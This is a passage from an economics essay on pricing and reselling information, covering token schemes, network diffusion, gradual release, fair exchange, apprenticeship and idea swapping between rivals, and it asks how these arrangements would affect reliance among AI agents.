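At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, B pays 1/12, or about 0.083, if each pair meets once a year. With monthly meetings the price is about 0.008, and with daily meetings about 0.0003. B loses almost nothing by waiting another day, but a holder that lets B leave without buying has roughly an even chance of losing the sale to its competitor. For AI agents that can contact each other within seconds, the price would be very close to zero.

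This result is not obvious, because B never meets both holders at once and cannot play one off against the other. In the Diamond paradox, small costs of going from one shop to the next let every shop charge the monopoly price. Ali and colleagues considered whether the delays in their market might protect sellers in the same way, but found that competition between holders outweighs this effect.

Low prices in later sales can also lower the price of the first. If the seller is willing to trade with whichever buyer she meets first, A and B would each rather be second and pay almost nothing, so neither will pay much to be first and the seller earns about zero. She can earn more by selling to A first and turning B away until A has bought. A then can't be second, so A pays 0.5.

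The seller doesn't need to promise that she will turn B away, because she and B gain more together if they wait until A has bought. If she sold to B at once, A could then get the information for almost nothing, so she and B would together gain only about 1, its value to B. If they wait, she gets 0.5 from A and B soon gets the information nearly free, for a joint gain of about 1.5. Even so, she earns only half of what she would have earned without resale.

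### Ten buyers and nine tokens

Adding buyers raises the seller's income only if they cannot resell. Ali and colleagues prove that once two agents have the information, its price tends to zero in every Markovian equilibrium as meetings become more frequent. By their argument, this holds even if buyers value the information differently. The price also falls quickly as more agents get the information. By the general formula in their appendix, when *m* agents have it and one buyer is left, that buyer pays 1/(2 + (*m* − 1)λ/*r*). The last of ten buyers can choose among ten holders and pays about 0.011, even if each pair meets only once a year.

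The table gives the seller's income from ten buyers who each value the information at 1, when meetings are very frequent.

| Arrangement | What the buyers pay | Seller's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can resell | Ten pay 0.5 each | 5 |
| Resale, and the seller trades with anyone | All pay about 0 | about 0 |
| Resale, with one chosen first buyer | One pays 0.5, nine pay about 0 | 0.5 |
| Resale, with payments in advance | Ten pay 0.5 each | 5 |

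The last row depends on behaviour that takes past payments into account. The paper's first version, *Reselling Information* (2020), described these payments as purchases of worthless tokens, and the scheme is easiest to follow in that form:

1. The seller offers nine tokens to the ten buyers and refuses to sell the information.
2. Once nine buyers have tokens, she sells the information to the tenth for 0.5.
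3. She and the tenth buyer now compete to sell it to the other nine, who get it for almost nothing.

A token only gives its owner a place behind the first buyer. But a buyer with a token gets the information nearly free, while the buyer left without one pays 0.5, so a token is worth 0.5. The seller can charge the full 0.5 because there are fewer tokens than buyers. If a buyer declines today, the others may buy the remaining tokens, while the seller loses almost nothing by waiting for her next meeting. She has no reason to sell the information early, since that would end the sale of tokens. She also wouldn't gain by offering it first to a buyer who has a token, because that buyer would rather wait.

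Buyers are willing to pay for tokens because of the same low resale price that cost the seller her income in the Markovian case. Nobody has to threaten or punish anyone. The journal version, *Reselling information* (2024), keeps both results.

The scheme needs buyers to see who has already paid. Ali and colleagues suggest recording the payments on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. A seller who faked extra payments on it would gain nothing, because each real buyer expects to pay 0.5 whatever the others have done. A blockchain could not simply enforce a ban on resale instead, because two agents can always trade a copy privately, where a program that punishes resale would not detect it. The proof also assumes that all buyers value the information equally and can all trade with one another. Ali and colleagues think the logic extends beyond these assumptions but have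 not proved it. The seller also needs exactly one token fewer than there are buyers, and AI buyers could be difficult to count because one agent could appear under several names.

For a short time, the scheme makes buyers rely on the seller. If someone destroyed her before she released the information, nine buyers would have paid for nothing. She already has their money and needs only the tenth buyer. After the release, the buyers no longer need her, so the scheme restores her income but gives the parties no lasting reason to keep the peace.

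### When only some agents can trade

*A decentralized model of information pricing in networks* (Polanski, 2007) studies buyers and sellers who can trade only with the partners they are linked to. In this model, the price between two partners is zero if their link is part of a loop, because the information can then reach the buyer by another route. Otherwise, the price is proportional to what the buyer gains by using the information and reselling it.

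Manea's *Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks* (2021) extended this to several sellers and to buyers who value the information differently. Suppose a seller can reach only A, A can also reach B, and B can also reach C. Each buyer values the information itself at 1, and each seller charges half of what a copy is worth to the buyer. C pays B 0.5, so a copy is worth 1.5 to B, who pays A 0.75. That makes a copy worth 1.75 to A, who pays the seller 0.875. The seller earns money from B and C without meeting them, because A pays more for a copy it can resell. Manea cites an argument by the economist Liebowitz that publishers benefited in this way after photocopiers appeared in 1959. They charged libraries more for journals than they charged individuals, and copying did not harm their profits.

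If the seller can also reach C directly, the four agents form a loop, and each buyer can get the information from two directions. In Manea's solution, where any linked pair may trade, the seller's income then falls from 0.875 to zero. If a seller has only two buyers and they can trade with each other, the seller would earn 0.5 by choosing which one to sell to first, but 0.75 by permanently cutting off contact with one of them. Sellers therefore have a reason to keep their customers apart, or to keep only one channel open to each.

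A few links per agent are enough to remove the seller's income. In the paper's *Supplement* (2021), Manea considers large networks in which links form at random. Once the average agent has slightly more links than the natural logarithm of the number of agents, a given seller almost certainly earns nothing. That threshold is about seven links per agent among a thousand agents and about fourteen among a million. AI agents that can message one another over the internet would easily pass it unless someone restricted their contacts. Sparse networks exist where trade is secret, as in Manea's example of insider traders, who pass tips along chains of family and friends.

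### What resale does to reliance

These prices also determine how much a buyer would lose by breaking with a supplier. Suppose only one agent still lacks the formula, which is worth 10 a year from next year on, or 90 in total. If there is one holder, the agent would pay 45 for the formula, so a break would lose it the other 45. If there are two holders, it can expect to pay almost nothing, but after a break with one, the other could charge 45 as a monopolist, so the agent would still lose 45. If there are three holders, a break with one leaves two to compete, so the agent would lose nothing.

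Manea finds a matching result for networks, where losing one of several possible suppliers hurts a buyer only if it had exactly two. The formula is worth 90 to the buyer in all three cases. Once a third agent has the formula, the buyer can attack any one of them without losing access to it.

Holders also lose little if a customer disappears, because once two agents hold the formula, selling to one more buyer brings in almost nothing. Resale does remove one motive for attack, since nobody needs to steal what it can buy for almost nothing. But agents may also want each other's computers or electricity, and trade in the formula would no longer restrain them from attacking. It could even set two holders against each other, because while one buyer remains, each holder could charge 45 if the other disappeared.

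All this assumes that a holder doesn't mind others having the information. Ali and colleagues leave out cases where the holder does mind, though they cite work by Muto on how this can deter resale. A formula might be worth 10 a year to a sole owner but only 4 a year to each of two competitors who both had it. The owner would lose 6 a year by selling a copy and the competitor would gain 4, so no price would suit both. The number of suppliers then stops growing, and payments for exclusivity, which Anton and Yao's inventor could obtain, can give both sides something to lose. An agent that sells general-purpose code to customers in unrelated businesses can't count on this.

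### Earning while copies are scarce

Copying and meeting take time, and some economists think these delays are enough to reward inventors. In *Perfectly competitive innovation*, Boldrin and Levine (2008) argue that competitive rents, which the owner of a scarce thing earns because others want it too, can and do pay for innovation without monopoly power. Manea describes an earlier paper of theirs in which users copy a good at a constant rate and rent out the copies. Each copy earns money while copies are scarce, so the creator can charge for those future earnings when selling the first one.

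They also warn against treating a small copying cost as zero, a point that Pollock (2005) singled out in *Boldrin and Levine*, his notes on an earlier draft. The distinction matters because, under the formula for *p*, the price reaches zero only if meetings are infinitely frequent.

A simple calculation shows how much scarcity could earn. Suppose each agent that could use the formula gains 10 a year from having a copy, and the number of copies doubles at regular intervals. While there are fewer copies than users, the users compete for them and pay the full 10 a year for each copy. With 1,000 users, this lasts until the tenth doubling, when there are 1,024 copies and the rent drops to zero. If buyers bid the first copy up to everything that it and its descendants will earn, it sells for the following amounts:

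| Copies double every | 1,000 users | 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Year | about 4,450 | about 1.6 million |
| Day | about 28 | about 28,700 |
| Minute | about 0.02 | about 20 |

The yearly figures use the discount factor of 0.9, but discounting makes almost no difference over days or minutes. A formula that cost 1,000 to develop would recover its cost if copies doubled every year. If they doubled every day, it would need a market of about 33,000 users, and if they doubled every minute, even a million users would not be enough. Boldrin and Levine's objection is therefore strongest for information that is cheap to produce and widely wanted, and for anything that takes a long time to learn or reproduce.

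Code and trained models are files, so agents can copy them as fast as they can send them. One holder can send a file to many buyers at once, so the number of holders can more than double with each round of resale. Some information would still spread slowly, for instance if each buyer had to run long tests before trusting it. If users lacked the processors to run a model, processors would be scarce, and their owners would collect the rent.

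Even a rent that covers the cost of development does little to preserve peace, because users depend on the holders of the information only while copies are scarce. In the table, that scarcity lasts ten doublings for a thousand users and twenty for a million. A thousand agents therefore have reason to protect the holders for ten days if copies double every day, and a million agents have reason to protect them for twenty minutes if copies double every minute.

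### Who pays for new information

Suppose the information costs 2 to produce and ten buyers value it at 1 each. Producing it would leave the group better off by 8, but a seller who can earn at most 0.5 won't do it. If she could also use the information herself and valued it at 1, she would get at most 1.5, which is still too little. Ali and colleagues conclude that without protection from resale, sellers have little incentive to acquire information even if they have a lot of market power. Manea thinks granting intellectual property rights may be the best policy when the first copy is expensive and the network is dense.

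Advance payments would cover the cost, since they bring in 5. However, the seller in that scheme already has the information when she starts collecting money. An agent that needed the money to do the research would be asking buyers to pay for a discovery that might never be made, and they could not use a sealed inspection to check it before paying.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, examine the same problem for journalists, researchers and artists whose work AI companies use. They argue that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of copying it, so producers have always depended on barriers to competition, such as the legal protection of copyright and patents or the difficulty of extracting useful insights from a mass of text. They expect AI to weaken both by making public information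 much easier to use. AI companies face the problem too, since competitors try to train models on the outputs of leading ones. This practice, called distillation, lets a competitor gain some of a model's abilities without buying a copy.

Vincent and colleagues think secrecy, government funding and private market power will then matter more. The United States relied on public money for basic research during the Cold War because markets funded too little of it. A firm large enough to profit from a discovery by itself can afford to fund the research, and has a strong incentive to keep the result secret. At the extreme, they fear a "capital singularity", in which one or a very few actors hold most of the money and information. Their position paper does not measure how far this has gone, but the argument fits the resale model well. An agent that can sell a discovery only once, for half of what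 one buyer gains, will often do better to use it secretly and not sell it. Other agents then don't come to rely on that agent for the information.

Vincent and colleagues propose that producers pool their information and negotiate as a group with AI companies. Pooling stops producers from underbidding one another, but it would not stop a buyer from passing on what it has bought. The groups would bargain over permitted uses, reporting requirements and future compensation as well as price. Such terms are easier to enforce against a handful of large companies that courts can reach than against thousands of AI agents trading copies in private. Regulators may also treat joint negotiation by sellers as price-fixing, so the proposal includes an explicit exemption from competition law.

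A pool might still create some mutual reliance if its members kept producing. Vincent and colleagues expect AI systems to need a constant supply of new information from people, and the people would need the payments. A company that stopped dealing with the pool would keep everything it had already copied and lose only what the members produced afterward.

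## Selling information in instalments

If a seller delivers half of a formula now and half next year, the buyer has a reason to stay on good terms until the second half arrives. Economists use the term "gradual release" for selling information in pieces, with a payment for each. They have mostly studied it as a way for sellers to get paid, but their models also show how long the buyer and seller continue to need each other.

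### Selling proof a little at a time

In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) consider a firm that might hire an agent for a project but doesn't know whether she is competent. She can prove that she is, but once the firm has seen the proof, it has no reason to pay for it. She can reduce this hold-up problem by proving her competence gradually. The paper shows when her best plan is to give away part of the information and then sell the rest "in dribs and drabs".

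An example with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose the firm gains 1 by hiring a competent agent, loses 1 by hiring an incompetent one, and thinks the two equally likely. It pays for each test before the agent takes it. Without a test, hiring is worth 0 on average. With one decisive test, the firm hires only a competent agent and gains 1 half the time, so it will pay up to 0.5 for the test.

Now suppose the agent sells two tests. Competent agents always pass the first, and incompetent agents pass it half the time. Three agents in four therefore pass, and two thirds of those are competent. Hiring an agent that has passed is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the firm will pay 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25 for the first test. The second test shows for certain whether the agent is competent. This raises the value of the firm's choice from 1/3 to 2/3, so the firm will pay another 1/3. A competent agent collects 0.58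 in total, compared with 0.5 from the single test.

In general, a test that raises the firm's belief from *p* to *p′* when the agent passes is worth 1 − *p*/*p′* to the firm, provided that *p* is at least a half. With *n* evenly spaced tests, a competent agent collects

*n* × (1 − 2^(−1/*n*)).

This comes to 0.67 for ten tests and approaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, as the tests become smaller.

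Giving part of the test away makes sense if the firm starts out more doubtful. If it thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the agent is competent, a decisive test is worth 0.2 to it. A weaker test that raises its belief to 50 per cent is worth nothing to the firm, because it would still only break even by hiring her. The agent may as well give that test away, since she can then sell the rest for between 0.5 and 0.69.

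She still earns less than the 1 she is worth to the firm, because the firm pays before it sees each result and so pays less to allow for the chance that she is incompetent. Hörner and Skrzypacz find that a third party lets the agent extract the maximum surplus. In the example, a third party could hold the firm's money and release it only if she passed. The firm would then agree to pay almost 1 for a pass, since it would pay nothing for a failure.

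Gradual testing mostly moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones. An incompetent agent collects 0.42 on average from the two tests, so the average over both kinds is still 0.5. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) point out in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* that in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model, a seller who does not yet know her own quality is indifferent between selling gradually and all at once. In some equilibria she sells everything in the first period.

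### When buyer and seller disagree

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez find a stronger reason to sell slowly. In their model the seller has no private information, but she and the buyer start with different beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. Their example is a manager deciding whether to update his firm's firewall. The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one 0. He is 90 per cent sure which choice is right, so he would pay only 0.1 to be certain. The seller of a security test thinks updating and not updating are equally likely to be right.

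If the seller can make only one offer, she earns 0.1. If she can make two, she starts with a free test that always raises an alarm if the manager is wrong, and raises one time in nine if he is right. After an alarm, the manager thinks he is equally likely to be right or wrong, since 0.1 × 1 = 0.9 × 1/9, and he will pay 0.5 for a decisive test. The seller puts the chance of an alarm at 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 5/9, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28.

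The manager, however, puts the chance of an alarm at 0.2 and expects to pay only 0.1 on average. The seller's extra income is in effect a bet between them. If the manager's belief is accurate, the seller will earn 0.1 on average, the same as from a single sale. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez suggest that a regulator who wanted to protect buyers might therefore ban free samples.

If the buyer and seller would go on disagreeing until the truth was fully known, each extra round of selling raises the seller's expected income. But the total stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, so later rounds add very little. Because the seller charges the full value of every piece, the buyer's expected payoff is always what he would get with no information at all. By his own estimate he would lose nothing if the seller disappeared, so instalments alone don't make a buyer reliant.

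### Promises that no court enforces

In these models the buyer pays before it gets each piece. Often one side has to deliver first and trust the other to pay, and if no court will enforce the promise, it has to be worth keeping. An agent keeps a promise only if the discounted future gains from the relationship are at least as large as what it would gain by breaking the promise now. If breaking it brings *b* today and the relationship brings *v* in every later period, the condition is

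*b* ≤ *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

This is the same as the condition for peace, except that an unpaid bill replaces the gain from conflict. Suppose a seller sends a buyer a new report every year. Each report is worth 40 to the buyer, who owes 30 after receiving it. By not paying, the buyer keeps 30 now but loses a net gain of 10 in each later year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those future gains are worth 90, so the buyer pays. At 0.7, they are worth only 23.3, so the buyer keeps the 30, and a seller who expects this sends no report.

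The condition also fails for patient agents if the relationship has a known end. Suppose a seller divides a body of information into ten pieces, each worth 9 to the buyer, and asks for 6 after each delivery. Once the tenth piece arrives, the buyer expects no more deliveries, so it has no reason to pay. The seller foresees this and doesn't send the tenth piece. That makes the ninth piece the last one, so the buyer has no reason to pay for it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier piece, so the seller sends nothing.

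This argument assumes that both sides know which piece is last and that each expects the other to reason this way. Requiring payment first doesn't remove the problem, because the seller could take the last payment and keep the last piece. If the seller loses nothing by sending that piece, it is indifferent between sending and withholding it. The last test in the hiring example depends on the same indifference. A seller that gained even slightly from withholding the last piece, perhaps by staying ahead of the buyer, would do so, and the exchange would unravel again.

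If the buyer doesn't know how much is left, it may keep paying. Suppose the deliveries are an hour apart, so that discounting hardly matters. If the buyer thinks after each delivery that there is an 80 per cent chance of another, it expects four more pieces on average, with a net gain of 3 from each. The total of 12 is more than the 6 it owes, so it pays. At a 50 per cent chance it expects only one more piece, for a gain of 3, so it keeps the money. The seller therefore has to hide the size of its stock, which is difficult if the buyer's agent inspected all of it before agreeing to the deal.

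A seller can also arrange the sale so that there is no last piece. Suppose the whole stock is worth 90 to the buyer and each delivery contains a quarter of the value that remains. The pieces are worth 22.5, 16.9, 12.7 and so on, and the buyer owes two thirds of each piece's value after receiving it. After the first delivery it owes 15. If it pays, it can look forward to keeping a third of the value of every later piece. With a discount factor of 0.9 between deliveries, each of these gains is worth 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 of the one before, so they add up to

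7.5 × 0.675 / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 15.6.

The buyer therefore pays. The debt and the future gains both shrink by a quarter with each later delivery, so it pays then too.

*Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) finds a similar pattern in a model where players disclose information over many rounds. Disclosure has to be gradual and open-ended. Most of it happens early, and later disclosures only compensate players for costs they have already incurred. In the numerical example, the buyer has 94 per cent of the value after ten deliveries and would then lose only about 1.2 from a break. Having no last piece solves the payment problem but leaves almost no mutual reliance after the first few rounds.

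The method also works only with information that is useful in parts. A collection of programs or market data can be split, but most of a password is worth little without the rest. Even when the information can be split, the seller eventually has only pieces left that aren't worth the trouble of sending.

If both sides know that there are only ten pieces, a third party can keep the sale from unravelling by holding the payments for the last three. When the seventh piece arrives, the buyer still expects a net gain of 9 from the last three, which is more than the 6 it owes, so it pays without help. The same is true of every earlier piece. But the third party needs a reason not to keep the money. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* notes that models of a single relationship usually treat third parties as external for convenience, although "at some level all enforcement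 is self-enforcement". The cloud providers in the sealed negotiation had such a reason because they wanted to keep their other customers.

### Fair exchange between computers

Computer scientists have studied the same difficulty as the problem of fair exchange, which is how two parties can swap digital items without either getting the other's item and withholding its own. In the early 1980s Manuel Blum proposed a method for swapping secret keys. The parties take turns revealing their keys one bit at a time, proving that each bit is genuine. At every point, each party needs about as much computation as the other to work out the remaining bits by trial.

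When each key has 100 bits and both parties have revealed 60, each would have to try up to 2^40 possibilities, about a trillion, to find the rest. If one stops after receiving the other's sixty-first bit, it has 2^39 possibilities left, so cheating has only halved its work. But this protects the parties only if they have similar computing power. An agent with a thousand times as much could find ten more missing bits in the same time, because 2^10 is about a thousand. It could stop early and find the rest of the other's key while the other was still searching. AI agents may differ in computing power by much more than that.

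In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner proved that no protocol can guarantee strict fairness without a trusted third party. In any exchange, one message must be the first to give its receiver everything it needs to obtain the other's item, and the receiver can then stop before the sender has what it wants in return. Gradual release avoids this only by accepting a weaker standard of fairness, which lets the side that stops early gain a small advantage.

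The third party can be a program instead of a person or firm. FairSwap, which Dziembowski, Eckey and Faust published in 2018, uses a program on a blockchain, the kind of public ledger that could record advance payments for tokens. A sale has four steps:

1. The seller encrypts the file and sends it to the buyer, together with digital fingerprints that commit the seller to the file and the key.
2. The buyer deposits the price with the program.
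3. The seller gives the program the key, which the buyer uses to decrypt the file.
4. If the file fails a test that they agreed on beforehand, the buyer sends the program a short proof of this and gets its money back. If no valid complaint arrives before a deadline, the seller gets the money.

The buyer and seller have to trust the blockchain but not each other. The buyer also has to specify in advance a test that a program can run, such as whether the file matches a known fingerprint. A buyer that can't yet tell what it wants would therefore need a sealed inspection before using FairSwap.

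Fair exchange also removes a reason for mutual reliance. In the example with shrinking pieces, the seller had to leave the buyer a third of each piece's value, or the buyer wouldn't have paid. If a program guarantees every payment, the seller can charge nearly the full value, so the buyer has almost nothing to lose by leaving.

### Teaching just fast enough

Even with a safe way to swap, some buyers can't afford to pay for everything at once. *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) examines this problem in training, where a novice can leave at any time and take what he has learned with him. The employer's most profitable arrangement is an apprenticeship that teaches him gradually until he knows everything. Rayo's example in Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Trainees Get Stuck with So Much Grunt Work?* (2018) is a sushi chef who might ask five million dollars to train someone straight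 away. The apprentice doesn't have the money, and once fully trained he would have no reason to pay it.

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), an earlier version, sets out the model in detail. An expert and a novice can trade knowledge for cash on the spot, but neither can make a binding promise about the future. Teaching costs the expert nothing and could be instant. The novice starts with no cash and no knowledge but can save what he earns.

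Suppose a fully trained novice produces 10 a year, both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, and savings grow by a factor of 1/0.9 a year. With two lessons, the expert's best plan is to give a free first lesson that lets the novice produce 9 a year. The novice saves his first year's 9, which grows to 10 a year later, and pays that for the second lesson. If he left instead, he would keep the 10 and go on producing 9 a year, which is worth 10 + 90 = 100. Paying leaves him with no cash but lets him produce 10 a year, which is also worth 100, so he is just willing to stay. With a larger first lesson he would be willing to pay less than 10 for the second, and with a smaller one he would have less than 10 to pay.

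The expert's income from this is worth 9 today. With three lessons, the novice produces 8.1, then 9, then 10. He pays 9 for the second lesson and 10 for the third, each worth 8.1 today, so the expert earns 16.2. With *n* paid lessons after the free one, the expert earns

*n* × *δ*^*n* × 10.

Each extra lesson adds a payment but delays and shrinks the others. If the number of lessons didn't have to be whole, the best *n* would be 1/|ln *δ*|. After the free lesson, the novice can produce a fraction *δ*^*n* of full output. At the best *n*, this fraction is 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, however patient the two sides are. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/*e* rule. The following table applies the formula with whole numbers of lessons and gives incomes and losses as present values.

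| Discount factor | Lessons, including the free one | Output after the free lesson | Expert's income | Novice's income | Lost through slow teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 34% | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
| 0.85 | 7 | 38% | 22.6 | 25.1 | 18.9 |
| 0.92 | 13 | 37% | 44.1 | 46.0 | 34.9 |
| 0.97 | 34 | 37% | 120.8 | 122.0 | 90.6 |

The rule still holds closely when knowledge is taught in whole lessons. Patience makes the apprenticeship longer, because a patient novice will give nearly as much for knowledge that arrives later, so the expert loses little by stretching the training. Garicano and Rayo say that the amount lost through slow teaching grows with patience. As a share of the total, however, it falls from 35 to 27 per cent. If the expert only had to cover a fixed cost of teaching, the most efficient contract would become shorter as the two sides became more patient.

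The best length for an apprenticeship depends on the discount factor, not on how quickly the novice can learn. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, it is about nine and a half years, whether the expert teaches once a year or once a day. An AI agent with no money would therefore wait just as long, even if it could copy the expert's whole file in a second. With money, it could buy a larger first lesson and finish sooner.

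Rayo describes the master as sharing secrets "at a rate just fast enough to keep you from abandoning them". He also thinks the model explains why trainees do so much menial work, since a novice with little knowledge can still compensate the master with effort. Since 2003 American hospitals have had to limit medical residents to an average of 80 hours a week. Rayo's model predicts longer residencies as a result, and he says this is happening in some places. This fits the theory but doesn't test it, since residencies could lengthen for other reasons. *Working to Learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) studies novices who can learn only by working. In every efficient contract, the novice first learns as fast as possible before the master slows the training down.

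### Buyers who already know a good deal

Garicano and Rayo's 2013 paper shows that an apprenticeship is shorter if the novice can already produce more than 37 per cent of full output without the expert. Below that level, the novice's existing skill makes no difference, because the expert would have taught that much for free anyway. Above it, the expert gives no free lesson and training covers only the remaining gap. At a discount factor of 0.9, a novice who starts at half of full output finishes in about six and a half years, and one who starts at 90 per cent finishes in one.

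The same number appears in Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), which compares the output of a fully trained worker with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the trained worker produces more than *e* (about 2.7) times as much, human careers are at least as profitable as before AI. Below that ratio, the senior has less knowledge to sell and training gets shorter. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says that AI now does the menial work that apprentices used as "currency" to buy knowledge. According to Garicano's Silicon Continent post *The AI Becker problem*, law firms could bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews, and this income paid for the associate's training.

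Instalments therefore keep AI agents trading longest when the seller knows much more than the buyer. Two agents with similar abilities would have little to teach each other and soon finish. Resale would also shorten the relationship, because the next novice could buy the same knowledge for much less from a buyer who has finished learning.

### What each side has to lose

Garicano and Rayo find that in the expert's best contract the novice is indifferent between staying and leaving in every period of the training. He would therefore lose nothing if the relationship ended, even in the middle of a ten-year apprenticeship. The expert would lose the payments still to come. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ten lessons, these are worth 38.7 to her in the second year, when nine remain, 32.8 in the sixth year, and 10 in the tenth.

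The knowledge that the expert withholds is also worth stealing. If the novice could take all of it in the second year, he would be 61 better off than if he stayed, before subtracting the costs of the theft. Any agent that holds back a valuable file to keep a customer faces the same risk of theft. Instalments give the customer a reason to behave only as long as it has no better way to get the rest.

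An expert who wanted the novice to have something to lose could charge less. At half price, the two would share the value of the remaining payments, and each would lose about 19 if they broke off in the second year. Neither would then attack the other for a gain smaller than that. Garicano and Rayo mention a comparable case, an international joint venture in a developing country. The local partner could ignore the agreement and set up on its own, but it won't while the technology still to come is valuable enough.

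Sometimes the side that pays has more to lose. *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers* (2025) models an employer that pays an expert to train a successor. If the employer stopped paying, it would face the cost of getting the half-trained successor up to standard. This threat keeps it paying, although under the best contract it never bears that cost. The threat ends once the successor is fully trained, which happens by the time the expert retires.

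Generous pricing can't delay the end either. In the half-price apprenticeship, what each side would lose from a break falls from 19 in the second year to 16 in the sixth, 5 in the tenth and nothing once the novice has the last lesson. Dividing a fixed stock of knowledge can keep two agents dependent on each other for years, but only while some of it remains undelivered. After that, they will still need each other only if at least one of them has learned something new in the meantime.

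## Exchange of ideas between rivals

Two agents that both keep having new ideas can trade them without money, a court or a third party, because an agent that stops contributing soon stops receiving. Even rival firms swap ideas, although any idea that one gives away also helps its competitor, and economists have worked out when this is in the firms' interest.

### Taking turns

*Conversations Among Competitors* (Stein, 2007) models two firms, A and B, that take turns speaking. A starts with an idea for making a product more cheaply. If A tells B, B has a chance *p* of having a further idea that builds on it. B can then tell A, which has the same chance of having the next idea. The exchange ends when one firm has no new idea or keeps quiet. Each firm can have its next idea only if it has heard the other's last one.

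Suppose every customer would pay up to 100 for the product, which at first costs 100 to make. The first idea cuts the cost by 10, and each later idea saves 90 per cent as much as the one before. A fifth of each firm's customers could also buy from the other firm. Competition for these shared customers pushes the price down to the higher of the two firms' costs, so a firm earns nothing from them unless its costs are lower than its rival's.

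If A keeps the first idea to itself, it earns 10 per customer. If it tells B, it earns nothing from the fifth of its customers that they share, so its average falls to 8, but it may get further ideas in return. If *p* is 0.5, the next idea is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 on average, the one after that 0.25 × 8.1, or about 2, and all the further ideas together about 8.2. A earns this on four fifths of its customers, which adds an average of 6.5 per customer. Telling B therefore earns A 8 + 6.5 = 14.5 per customer, compared with 10 if it keeps the idea to itself.

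In general, write *θ* for the share of customers the firms compete for, *β* for the ratio between the value of one idea and the last (0.9 here), and *g* for the saving from the latest idea. Telling the other firm pays when

*θ* × *g* ≤ (1 − *θ*) × *g* × *pβ* / (1 − *pβ*),

which simplifies to

*pβ* ≥ *θ*.

The right-hand side of the longer inequality has the same form as the future gains that make a promise worth keeping, with *pβ* as the discount factor. In the example, *pβ* is 0.45 and *θ* is 0.2, so the firms talk. If they competed for half their customers, A would keep quiet.

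The saving *g* cancels out, so the firms are as willing to share the tenth idea as the first. Later ideas are worth less, but a firm also gains less by hiding them. Neither firm knows which idea will be the last, so the exchange doesn't unravel from the end as the sale of ten known pieces did.

A firm could also lie. In the model, B discovers that an idea is worthless only after the conversation is over. If ideas did not build on one another, A would present a worthless idea as a real one and keep collecting B's ideas. B would do the same, and Stein proves that honest exchange could not be sustained. When ideas do build on one another, a worthless idea gives B nothing to build on, so B has no new idea to offer A in return.

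### Why the best ideas stay in small groups

After talking to A, B might meet a third firm, C, which also competes for a fifth of B's customers. C might be able to take the idea further, but the latest idea contains the earlier ones, so B would have to give away everything it has learned. If A and B produced two ideas, B's cost has fallen by 19. Telling C would cost B a fifth of that, or 3.8, and bring further ideas worth 5.9. If A and B produced three ideas, telling C would cost 5.4 and bring only 5.3, so B keeps quiet.

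Stein concludes that undeveloped ideas can travel far through a network of competitors, while the most valuable ones tend to stay with the few who worked them out. With unrestricted resale, by contrast, a formula spreads until its price is close to zero, because its sellers don't mind who else has it. Rivalry can therefore help preserve reliance, because if B won't tell C, A and B can get their best ideas only from each other.

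With *p* at 0.5, a conversation produces only two ideas on average, so a lasting relationship needs new subjects. Suppose A and B start a new conversation every year and each is equally likely to have the opening idea. The firm with the opening idea gains 4.5 by talking, and the other gains 14.5 because it would otherwise have had nothing. Each firm therefore gains 9.5 a year on average, and at a discount factor of 0.9 it would lose about 86 if the relationship ended. This is nearly the same as the buyer's loss of 90 in the grain trade, and it does not shrink over time.

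However, rivalry also increases what a firm could gain by attacking. After a conversation that produced two ideas, A and B earn nothing from the customers they share. If B were gone, A would earn an average of 3.8 more per customer. The more closely two agents that exchange ideas in this way competed, the less reason they would have for peace.

### Engineers in rival steel mills

In the 1980s about 40 American steel producers ran minimills, plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied how their engineers traded know-how, the practical skill that makes a process run well. An engineer with a problem would phone someone he had met at a conference, who often worked for a competitor. The other engineer helped if the information wasn't vital to his own firm and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Nobody kept accounts, but people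 who received help felt strongly obliged to return it.

Von Hippel took his sample from a published list of 45 firms, as he reports in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986), an earlier version of the study. He chose the four largest and six others at random, then interviewed managers, mostly by telephone. All ten firms reported trading know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some had trained a competitor's workers without charge or sent staff to help set up its equipment. Interviewees suggested an eleventh firm, Quanex, as an exception. It was not on the list, and it did not trade. Quanex said that it had nothing to learn from minimills and that its real competitors, makers of specialty steel, usually kept their methods secret.

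von Hippel calculated that so much trading would be very unlikely (a probability below 0.01) if only half of all minimills traded. But he had picked only six of the firms at random, and the chance that all six would trade under that assumption is 1 in 64, or about 0.016. He also couldn't check what firms said about their own trading, although the ten accounts were detailed and very similar.

He explains the trade as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose two firms each have a different piece of know-how. Each piece is worth *R* to a firm when both have it, and Δ*R* more to a firm that has it alone. If *R* is 10 and Δ*R* is 4, a firm earns the following:

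| | The other firm shares | The other firm keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 20 | 10 |
| It keeps quiet | 24 | 14 |

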